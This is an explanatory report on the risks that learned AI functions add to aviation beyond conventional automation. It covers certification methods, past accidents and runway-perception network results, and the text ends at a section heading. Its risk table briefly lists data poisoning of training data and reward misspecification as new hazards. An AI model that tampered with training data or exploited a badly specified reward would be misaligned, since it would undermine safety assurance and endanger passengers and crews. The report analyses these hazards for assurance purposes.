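# Risks that AI brings to aviation and conventional automation does not: unexpected behaviour, how to characterise it, and how to assure against it

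## How aircraft automation is built and checked, and how learned functions differ

Aircraft automation is equipment that flies, navigates or watches for hazards without continuous human control. An autopilot holds height and heading. A flight management system computes the route and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Collision-avoidance equipment tracks nearby aircraft and issues climb or descend instructions to the crew. Automation on the ground also has a long history. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) dates the first computers in air traffic control to the 1960s and 1970s, when controllers began to work from merged radar and beacon data.

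Nearly all of this is conventional automation, meaning that engineers decide what the equipment should do, write that down as requirements, and then write software to match. To make a learned function, developers instead collect data, or define a reward, and run a training program that adjusts a mathematical model (usually a neural network) until its outputs fit the data or earn a high reward. A learned function can do something that is not in its requirements and that its designers did not foresee, even when every part is working and the code has no mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are working out how to approve learned functions, starting from the methods they already use for conventional ones.

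### One function, from requirement to test

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown. They cut the wing's lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can work effectively. If they rose while the aircraft was still a few metres up, it would drop onto the runway. The following example of how a manufacturer might develop automatic spoilers is much simplified and uses invented numbers.

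The work starts from an aircraft requirement: the aircraft must stop within a stated landing distance. From it, systems engineers derive a system requirement, which is that the spoilers extend by themselves within one second of touchdown and never extend in flight. No sensor measures "touchdown", so the software requirement one level down has to pin the word to things a computer can read. The software shall command extension when the crew has armed the spoilers, both thrust levers are at idle, and the switches on both main landing-gear legs have shown the leg compressed for 100 milliseconds. A programmer turns that into a few lines:

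```
if armed and levers_idle and left_ms >= 100 and right_ms >= 100:
    extend_spoilers()
```

Testing then moves from the software up to the whole aircraft. A software tester supplies a 99-millisecond input and expects no command, supplies a 100-millisecond input and expects the command, and then makes each condition false in turn to check that the spoilers stay down. A systems team repeats the tests on a rig with real switches and actuators. Finally, a test crew lands the aircraft and measures how far it rolls. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the same sequence in general terms: requirements for the aircraft, the system and the item (a single piece of hardware or software), then the item's design, then verification of the item, the system and the aircraft.

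Traceability is the record that links these levels. Each line of code points to the requirement it implements, each requirement points to the one above it, and each test points to the requirement it checks. An auditor can follow the links down to see whether the code implements "never in flight", or up to find out why a particular line exists. The developer has to justify or remove any line that has no requirement above it. This upward check is the closest thing conventional software has to evidence that it contains nothing beyond its requirements.

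It is not evidence that the requirements are right. To show that, engineers have to argue at each level that the lower requirements are complete and correct, a step they call validation. For instance, the reason for specifying both landing-gear legs rather than either one comes from the safety assessment.

### Hazards, severity and rigour

Early in a project, before anyone examines the detailed implementation, safety engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do and work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. For example, if the spoilers fail to rise on landing, the aircraft takes longer to stop, which might be classed as major, but if they rise while it is still just above the runway, the aircraft could be destroyed.

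The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on system safety for transport aircraft, defines those labels. It sets out five severity classes and a permitted frequency for each. The class determines the design assurance level (DAL) in the last column.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
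| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, an overloaded crew, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

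The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were working on Concorde. They assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that no aircraft had more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

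Each number in that sum was a round estimate. The FAA has kept the result because the service record has been acceptable, but it warns applicants against relying on that result. The figures are not accident-rate goals. A calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, in which a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average.

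The single-failure rule explains the two landing-gear switches. With only one, a switch stuck in the "compressed" position could raise the spoilers during the last seconds of an approach, when the crew has armed them and the levers are already at idle. Engineers look for such cases with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and trace each failure up to its effect on the aircraft. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the unwanted event down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If each switch sticks once in 100,000 hours, and the two fail independently, the chance that both stick during a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. This multiplication is not valid if a single cause can affect both switches, such as water in a connector that carries both signals, so the FAA expects a separate analysis of common causes.

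This arithmetic works for parts that wear out or break, but not for design mistakes, because a wrong line of code is wrong on every aircraft from the first day and has no failure rate to multiply. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively. For systems that perform complex functions, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can enumerate all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Applicants may then use development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the worst effect determines the DAL, which expresses how rigorous that work must be.

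The industry software standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, as the spoiler tester did by making the conditions false one at a time. At level C, they need only show that every statement has run. The required level also depends on the kind of aircraft. The FAA roadmap says level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause loss of control.

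For a DAL, regulators accept evidence about the development process in place of a measured probability of failure. Nobody has confirmed from operating records that level A software fails only once in a billion hours. Much of the process evidence consists of traces from requirements to code and tests, so a function that cannot be traced this way lacks much of the evidence regulators accept.

Three documents cover most of how aircraft automation is built and checked. ARP4754 governs the development of the aircraft and its systems, from requirements down to the point where hardware and software teams take over. ARP4761 governs the safety assessment, including the hazard assessment and the failure analyses. DO-178C, which dates from December 2011, governs the software. The current revision of ARP4754 is ARP4754B, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023).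 SAE International published ARP4761A, *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), in the same month, and its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) in June 2026. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), an active circular, still recognises the older ARP4754A.

### How conventional automation goes wrong

The methods above deal fairly well with failed parts, because designers assume from the start that any single part will fail on any flight. Errors are harder to deal with. The FAA circular defines a failure as an occurrence after which something no longer works as intended, and an error as a mistake by a person, whether in flying, maintenance or design. Errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures.

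Some errors remain in software that has been through the whole process. AirPro News' *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (2026) describes a navigation-software anomaly that emerged in 2024 and threatened to delay certification of two new versions of the 737 MAX. The FAA ruled that the anomaly was not a safety risk (Comoglio, *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review*, October 2026).

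Other faults are in the requirements themselves, so testing against the requirements cannot find them. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in gusty wind on a wet runway, touching down on one main landing-gear leg first. The software kept the ground spoilers from deploying for about nine seconds, until the other leg was down. It was correctly following a rule meant to prevent them from deploying in flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

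The best-known case is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. So Boeing added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed too high an angle. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two, and it could act again after the pilots had countered it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly, and both crews lost control in crashes that killed 346 people.

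MCAS did what its requirements called for. The mistake was in the hazard assessment, where Boeing classed unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. Setting a severity class too low relaxes the requirements that follow from it, including how much redundancy the design must have. Analysts may still take credit for the crew's reactions. The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error, and lets an applicant assume the crew will complete a corrective action if they can recognise the indications and the workload is not excessive. But the applicant must now verify both points with pilots and human-factors specialists. The 2024 edition also carries out an instruction from Congress, in a law passed after the two accidents, to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly.

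A third way automation can go wrong is by working as designed but doing something the crew does not expect. This can happen without a broken part or a bad requirement in the usual sense. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings called these events "automation surprises" in a 1997 chapter. They usually involve modes. On early A320s, for example, pilots used the same knob to set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on which mode was active. Investigators of a 1992 crash near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people, thought it likely that the crew had meant to select an angle of 3.3 degrees but had instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

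The FAA concludes from this history that pilots need a solid understanding of the automation's modes, operation and malfunctions. This is a realistic requirement when the automation has modes to learn. In each of the cases above, investigators could identify a definite cause that engineers could change, such as a false sensor reading, a condition in the landing logic or the meaning of a knob.

### How a network learns its function

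Suppose an engineer wants a function that takes a camera image of a runway and returns how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline. Nobody can write a rule that turns a million pixel values into that distance for every runway in every light. So the engineer collects example images, each with the true distance measured by other means, and trains a neural network on them.

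A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. The image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the answer. Before training, the weights are random, so the answer is useless.

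Training changes the weights to reduce an error score, the loss. For this task the loss could be the average squared error over the N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ( f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ )²

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the true distance for that image, w the full set of weights, and f(xᵢ; w) the network's answer. The training program calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. These slopes together form the gradient, ∇L. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

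w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of images at each step. The engineers keep some images out of training and use them afterwards to check that the network also does well on pictures it was not fitted to, a property called generalisation.

Reinforcement learning, the other common method, uses a reward instead of true answers. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts the weights so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. To train a controller to keep an aircraft on the centreline, an engineer could reward every second the aircraft spends close to it.

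For a learned function, people still design the network's layout, choose the data, and write the formula for the loss or reward and the software that performs the multiplications. But training sets the weights, which determine what the function does. The loss is an average over the training examples, so if a kind of runway is missing from them, the loss doesn't measure how the function performs on it. Every part of the multiplication software can be traced to a requirement, but, as the FAA points out, none of the thousands of weights it multiplies can.

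### Frozen or changing, adviser or actor

The FAA divides such functions by whether they keep learning in operation. Developers train learned AI and freeze it before use, so it doesn't change in operation and gives the same output for the same input. They can use data collected in service to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before use. Learning AI keeps changing while it operates. No one can qualify every version, because there may be a new one after every flight, and assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats assuring the learning process as a research topic and notes that such a system could adapt in ways that weaken the safety it had at approval. From here on, "learned function" means a frozen one unless otherwise stated.

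EASA uses a different yardstick, the division of work between the system and the human. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

- Level 0 covers automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1 covers assistance: the system helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2 covers cooperation and collaboration, in which the system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
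- Level 3, advanced automation, covers operations with little or no human intervention in real time.

A higher level does not imply more sophisticated technology. A conventional automatic landing system has no learned components but acts on its own under a pilot's supervision. The level also does not determine the DAL. A Level 1 advisory function that gives a crew a wrong figure just before take-off could do more harm than a Level 2 function that reduces fuel consumption in the cruise.

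### Uses in 2026

The most visible new system is in air traffic management. Pope (2026) reported in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* that the FAA awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026 for an AI-enabled airspace-management system named SMART. The agency launched it on 21 September. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that SMART combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and weather disruption. Airports in the Washington area received it first, according to Graham (2026) in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*. In EASA's terms, a tool that helps people anticipate traffic would be at about Level 1.

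Collision avoidance is further along in the approval of airborne equipment. Engineers wrote the logic of the older system, TCAS, around particular encounter scenarios. For its successor, ACAS X, they specified a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts, and had a computer calculate the best advice for each situation. The FAA counts this as machine learning, but it is a borderline case because the result is a set of lookup tables computed from a model that people wrote, not a network fitted to recorded flights. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, has had an industry performance standard since December 2020. According to an FAA (2026) status report, the agency signed the matching technical standard order, its minimum standard for a type of equipment, on 26 February 2026.

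Cockpit advisers are at the demonstration stage. FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's conference in Cologne in September 2026. It is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Flight testing is further along in military aircraft. Dassault Aviation has flown two AI cockpit algorithms on its Rafale fighter, with a version of the aircraft planned for the 2030s in mind (AirPro News, 2026, *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter*).

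## Which risks are new with AI and which are not

The FAA treats problems in how people and automation work together as human-factors and automation problems, not AI problems, unless AI adds a risk that other automation might not have. For example, a pilot misreading a display is a human-factors problem even if a neural network computed the number shown.

The FAA doesn't spell out how to tell whether AI has added a risk. Three questions make the rule usable:

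1. Does the risk occur in conventional automation?
2. Would existing methods find it, or limit how often it happens or how much harm it does?
3. Does learning change its cause?

A risk is not new if it already occurs in conventional automation, existing methods cover it, and machine learning does not change it. It is new in degree if engineers know it from conventional automation but learning gives it another cause or makes it harder to find. It is new in kind if its cause exists only in learned functions and existing methods neither find nor bound it. A risk is not new just because existing methods miss it. They missed the flaw in the Warsaw landing logic and the wrong severity class for MCAS, and neither system used machine learning.

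### Why nobody can trace a weight

Suppose the runway-camera function must give the aircraft's distance from the centreline to within two metres. Engineers can validate that requirement in the usual way, for instance by showing that a larger error could put a wheel off the runway. The requirements one level down would have to state how pixels become a distance, but training produces them as weights instead of an engineer writing them. The FAA therefore treats the trained network as its own lower-level requirements. For the spoilers, a designer turned "touchdown" into two switches and 100 milliseconds, and could explain each choice. No engineer can explain what about a runway makes a weight of, say, −0.037 correct, or show that all the weights together satisfy the two-metre requirement.

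Tests of the software that does the multiplying don't show whether the distance is correct, because the software would also pass them with the random weights the network had before training.

Measuring test coverage doesn't help with a network either. In the spoiler code, testers investigate any line that no test has run, because it may be one that no requirement calls for. In a network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

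A failure mode and effects analysis of a landing-gear switch can draw on long experience of switches that stuck open or closed. A neural network's estimate of the aircraft's position can be four metres off even though no part has broken. The error occurs on some set of images, perhaps those of wet runways at dusk, and nobody has a list of such sets. The FAA warns that analysts may be unable to identify this kind of misbehaviour at all, and suggests extensive stress testing of the item, then more tests on the system and the aircraft.

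Part of the safety assessment stays the same with AI. In the functional hazard assessment, analysts can still write "shows a wrong distance without warning" and classify the effect of that error. But they can't say which conditions cause the error or how often those conditions will arise.

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), from an EU-funded project, lists inconsistent outputs from identical inputs among the problems of assessing AI. This problem applies to systems that keep learning or choose their outputs partly by chance. A frozen network gives the same answer to the same input, but its answer to an image nobody has tried is hard to predict.

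In September 2024, 21 members of the consortium spent two days on bow-tie analysis, an existing method that places threats to the left of a hazardous event, consequences to the right and safety barriers in between. They judged it unsuitable for higher levels of automation because it represents straight chains of cause and effect but not behaviour that emerges from interactions. This was the opinion of one workshop, and the systems it considered were too immature for a full risk assessment. The consortium still proposes fault trees and failure mode analysis for learned functions, for example to trace a false warning back to poor data.

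### Ten candidate risks

| Risk | Occurs in conventional automation? | Do existing methods find or bound it? | Does learning change the cause? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Yes | Yes, with failure analysis and redundancy | No | Not new |
| Mode confusion (the crew misjudges which mode is active) | Yes | Largely, through display design and training | No | Not new |
| Out-of-distribution error | Only a rough counterpart: a case the rule's author missed | No | Yes, the cause is a gap in the data | New in kind |
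| Shared error in redundant copies | Yes | Partly, through common-cause analysis | Yes, copies can share training data | New in degree |
| Reward misspecification (training rewards the wrong thing) | Only a rough counterpart: a wrong requirement | No, reviewers can read the reward but not the behaviour it will produce | Yes | New in kind |
| Fabricated text | No | No | Yes | New in kind |
| Data poisoning (someone tampers with training data) | Yes, as tampering with code or databases | Partly, through control of files and access | Yes, altered examples replace altered code | New in degree |
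| Drift (conditions move away from those assumed) | Yes | Partly, through in-service monitoring | Yes, the function fits the conditions in its data | New in degree |
| Regression after retraining (a new version loses an old ability) | Yes, after software updates | Partly, through repeated tests | Yes, retraining can change every weight | New in degree |
| Over-trust | Yes | Partly, through human-factors evaluation and training | Sometimes, when the output seems human | New in degree |

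The claim that out-of-distribution errors are new with AI is the easiest to dispute, because the Warsaw software also encountered a landing that its designers hadn't provided for. But anyone who read its written rule could have worked out in advance what it would do if one leg touched down nine seconds before the other. Nobody can predict from a network's weights what it will do when it first encounters a snow-covered runway. Reward misspecification differs from a wrong requirement in a similar way. MCAS did what its requirements stated, whereas a badly chosen reward can produce behaviour that nobody specified.

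Shared errors have long occurred in conventional systems. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues note in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that redundant computers running the same faulty software can fail together, and that even separately written programs may not fail independently. With AI, separately trained networks can also fail together if their training data have the same gap.

The FAA intends to handle drift through the in-service safety programme that already covers conventional equipment. Retraining is harder to fit into existing practice. An engineer who edits one line of the spoiler code can argue that the other lines are unchanged and choose tests on that basis, but retraining may change every part of the model.

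The FAA treats fabricated text mainly as a hazard in development work, where a language model that helps to write software, tests or traces might invent some of the content. Its concern about over-trust is that people describe AI as a colleague. A crew that thinks of a system as a copilot may expect it to fail as a person would, but the system's malfunctions are notably different from human errors.

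### ACAS X: advice computed from penalties

In the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, part of the link from requirement to behaviour remains. Engineers wrote the motion model and the penalties, reviewers can argue about both, and anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same tables. But the engineers did not write the advice. If the equipment tells a crew to descend, it does so because descending had the lowest expected penalty in that situation, and no requirement specifies a descent in that encounter.

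A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the advice depends on the penalties. Let a collision cost 1,000,000 points and an alert cost 10, and assume that an alert always prevents the collision. Alerting is then worthwhile whenever

p × 1,000,000 > 10

where p is the chance of a collision without an alert, so the equipment alerts above a chance of 1 in 100,000. If an engineer doubles the alert penalty to cut down on needless alerts, the threshold moves to 2 in 100,000 and the advice may change in many encounters that the engineer never looked at.

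The older TCAS could also give bad advice in an unforeseen encounter. With ACAS X, a reviewer has more trouble finding the reason for a particular piece of advice, but can still inspect everything that produced it. By the three questions, this risk is new in degree. If a neural network trained on recorded flights gave the advice, the reviewer could no longer inspect everything that produced it.

### The X-15: a controller that adjusted itself

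The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in very thin air and a strong effect lower down, so no single gain suited a whole flight. The gain determines how far the surfaces move to counter a given rotation. On one of the three aircraft, engineers installed a system that set its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Designers therefore didn't need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, which is also part of the appeal of a learned function.

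The system flew 65 times, and NASA considered it superior to the fixed-gain version for flights out of the atmosphere. But its self-adjustment also caused faults. Electrical noise or the pilot's own commands could drive the gain down at a bad moment. On two flights, large signals masked the small oscillation that the system was measuring, so the gain rose past the stable limit and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

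Major Michael Adams died in this aircraft on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because it didn't count as flight-critical. The aircraft drifted in yaw. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and his control inputs matched the mode that was not selected. The aircraft went into a spin and came out in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

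*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the crash as the only aerospace accident, as of 2014, to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Even so, most of the chain of causes, including the untested equipment and the instrument with two modes, could have occurred on a conventional aircraft. The final oscillation differs from a conventional failure in degree. Nobody had chosen the gain at that moment, but engineers had written the rule that set it, and they knew the controller tended to oscillate near maximum gain.

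*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* focuses on how the controller and the aircraft's motion may have combined to cause the instability. Barshi and colleagues instead start from the electrical fault. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared, and they think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the adaptive system when he took manual control.

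The X-15 is a closer precedent for AI that keeps learning in operation than for a network with frozen weights, because its controller adjusted a few of its gains in flight. Even with so few gains able to change, noise or an unusual manoeuvre was enough to push them to bad values.

### Is it enough to verify behaviour?

Some people in the industry think it should hardly matter whether a system is learned from data or designed conventionally. At a business-aviation convention panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of the avionics company Collins Aerospace argued for verifying each feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, said that tuning a filter mathematically and teaching it with data were both valid. The Aerospace Industries Association similarly argues in *Policy Principles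 for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that systems that do the same job should meet the same safety requirements, and that current certification largely suits learned AI.

They are right about the safety target, because a wrong distance from the centreline is equally dangerous whether a network or a hand-written formula produced it. But regulators do not accept complex conventional software on test results alone, so approving a learned function that way would hold it to a lower standard than conventional software at the same level. Ford also pointed out that a frozen network gives the same output for the same input. This helps engineers reproduce a fault, but a camera on an aircraft hardly ever delivers the same image twice.

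In practice, the companies also do more than test behaviour. Collins agreed with the FAA on a way to approve a small level D neural network that recommends cruise altitudes. Its submission described the training data and training procedure as well as the test results, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins. Durand told the same panel that developers must prove their training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. This requirement does not arise for hand-written rules, because they are not trained on data.

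A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's standards, had already compared the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the usual way of developing machine learning. The results came out in spring 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021). EUROCAE called the work a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

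Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise six concerns from it. Two are about the broken link: development assurance wasn't designed for specifications that consist of data, and such specifications don't fit the usual practice for requirements and traceability. Gaps in training data can lead to unintended behaviour that is hard to find with ordinary verification. Designers and users may be unable to interpret what the system does. The sixth concern, which is easier to overlook, is that conventional equipment receiving a network's output must handle a value whose accuracy engineers can describe only statistically.

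The committee reached its finding by comparing documents, not from a failed attempt at approval. The old standards are still useful but insufficient on their own, which fits what happened at Collins, where the FAA used its existing process and asked for extra evidence.

Much of the disagreement disappears once regulations are distinguished from guidance. The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for learned AI, since they require only that equipment does its intended job and that any failures have acceptable effects. But it thinks the guidance on how to show this for software and complex hardware is inadequate. So the industry association has a good case for keeping the safety requirements as they are, and the committee also has a good case for new ways of showing that a system meets them. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee planned to cover only levels C and D in the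 first release of its new standard, and had not agreed on guidance for the hardest cases, levels A and B.

### Risks in organisations

All of these positions concern the equipment and the evidence for it. In *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) studied the people around the equipment. They interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI, who averaged 31 years of working experience, and sorted the answers using a framework that covers risks in structures, organisations, technology, knowledge and culture. They identified eleven risks, most of which a failure analysis of the equipment would not show.

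Several of the eleven risks are not new with AI. Pilots were moving from flying to monitoring long before anyone proposed a neural network for the cockpit. One interviewee observed that crews already use attractive uncertified tools as their main source of information, although they are told not to. Hayes and Skogstad cite the 737 MAX as proof that software disasters are not unique to AI, and say that a comparison with earlier automation is still needed. Their study had ten interviewees and no such comparison, so the list is a good source of hypotheses but does not establish that all eleven risks are new.

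Other answers describe old organisational problems that machine learning makes worse. Regulators worried that new versions would arrive before anyone could assess how the previous one performed in service, and one expert noted that each round of retraining can create hazards that earlier versions did not have. Some AI specialists come from industries where rare cases matter less, and do not allow for them until a regulator raises the point. A rare emergency also contributes little to a training loss averaged over mostly normal flights. Large networks can still memorise individual examples, so another interviewee's claim that machine learning does not remember special cases is too strong.

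The clearest candidate for a new organisational risk arises in accident investigation. After the Warsaw accident, investigators could point to a condition in the landing logic, and engineers could change it. One of the experts thought it almost impossible to work back from an AI system's bad outcome to the change that would prevent it. Investigators might still find the input that triggered the error, and developers could add similar examples to the training data and retrain the system. But they would then have to assess a new set of weights, and they could not point to a line of code as evidence that the fault had gone.

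## Wrong outputs on unfamiliar, altered or manipulated inputs

A perception network, such as the runway-camera function, uses a sensor signal to estimate something in the world. Like other learned functions, it can produce a wrong output even when every component works correctly.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for a system whose neural network is small enough to follow step by step. The system uses a runway image to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline in metres and its heading relative to the centreline in degrees. Ordinary software first crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the image to 128 by 256 grey pixels. It then divides the image into 128 squares and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each, which gives an 8 by 16 grid of numbers.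 It shifts all the numbers so that their average is 0.5. The network passes them through layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, which multiply and add them to produce the offset and heading.

If fog fills the view and every pixel is the same mid-grey, all 128 input numbers become 0.5. The network still returns an offset and a heading, perhaps 1.5 metres left and 2 degrees right, because it can multiply and add any numbers and has no output for "no runway in view". Equipment that checks only whether the values are in a sensible range would accept them.

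Because a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, chance comes in only through which inputs arrive. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines the probability of failure as

P(wrong) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, and 1(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the answer is an estimate, such as an offset, it counts as wrong when it differs from the true value by more than a stated limit.

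The formula implies that a network's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. For example, a network might be wrong on one daytime image in 1,000 and one night image in five (invented numbers). If 5% of an operator's landings are at night, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.1%. For an operator with 60% of its landings at night, the same network's failure rate is about 12%.

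An image can cause an error because it is unlike the training data, because it differs slightly from one the network handles well, or because it contains a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Overconfidence is a separate problem, which keeps other equipment from discounting an estimate that is already wrong.

### Daytime training and night images

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. The taxiing network shows the effect of such inputs clearly because its developers varied only the lighting. In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, they drove a Cessna 208B along a runway at Grant County International Airport and recorded one frame per second from a camera on the right wing. They recorded in morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions, then trained one network on each condition and a fifth on all four. The fifth network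 had 179,327 training images, about four times as many as each of the others.

Paul and colleagues report how each network did on test images from each condition. Lower figures are better.

| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
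| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Networks trained in any of the three daytime conditions perform nearly as well in the other two, but badly at night. Darkness alone does not explain this, because the network trained at night does just as badly by day. That network is also mediocre on night images, which suggests that they contain less usable information. The afternoon network's error of 68.9 at night is therefore probably due partly to unfamiliar conditions and partly to less informative images. Adding night images to the training data removes most of the error but leaves 15.7, roughly five times the daytime figure.

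The combined network was trained on all four lighting conditions in the table, so its results do not show how it would perform in rain, in snow or with the sun low ahead. Paul and colleagues still take the results as a sign that it generalises across lighting conditions.

These figures are losses, and it is easy to read too much into them. The program averages the squared errors in offset and heading together, which mixes square metres with square degrees. If it simply adds the squares, a loss of 68.9 could mean that offsets are typically 8.3 metres out and headings perfect, or that headings are typically 8.3 degrees out and offsets perfect. The average also hides rare large errors. With perfect headings, the loss would be about 3.2 whether every offset was 1.8 metres out or 99 in 100 were exact and the other was 18 metres out. The loss also doesn't show whether the errors in successive frames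 all point the same way, which largely determines whether the aircraft leaves the runway.

All of these images come from one simulator. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) tested how much the image source matters for runway detectors, which draw a box around each runway in an image. They generated about 110,000 views of approaches to 260 airports from five sources: X-Plane, Microsoft's Flight Simulator, and three services based on satellite pictures. They trained the detectors on half the airports and tested them on the other half. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on every other source, and the one trained on all five did best overall. The runways had the same shapes in every source, so the X-Plane detector had apparently fitted the way X-Plane draws them. The taxiing network does a different job, but its daytime losses of 2.7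 to 3.7 are weak evidence of how it would perform with a real camera. The test images in *LARD 2.0* were also synthetic, and all showed good weather.

The same study shows that being "out of distribution" differs from being "outside the approved conditions". Its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the detector is meant to work, covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, with limits on sideways position, descent path and bank. The study also labelled runways just beyond those limits, up to twice the permitted range. A detector trained only inside the ODD still found 4,632 of 8,178 such runways, while one trained on both groups found 7,808. Nothing in the network changes abruptly at the ODD's limits, so it can work beyond them, and it can also fail within them on a combination of conditions that the training data lacked.

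### Small changes to a familiar image

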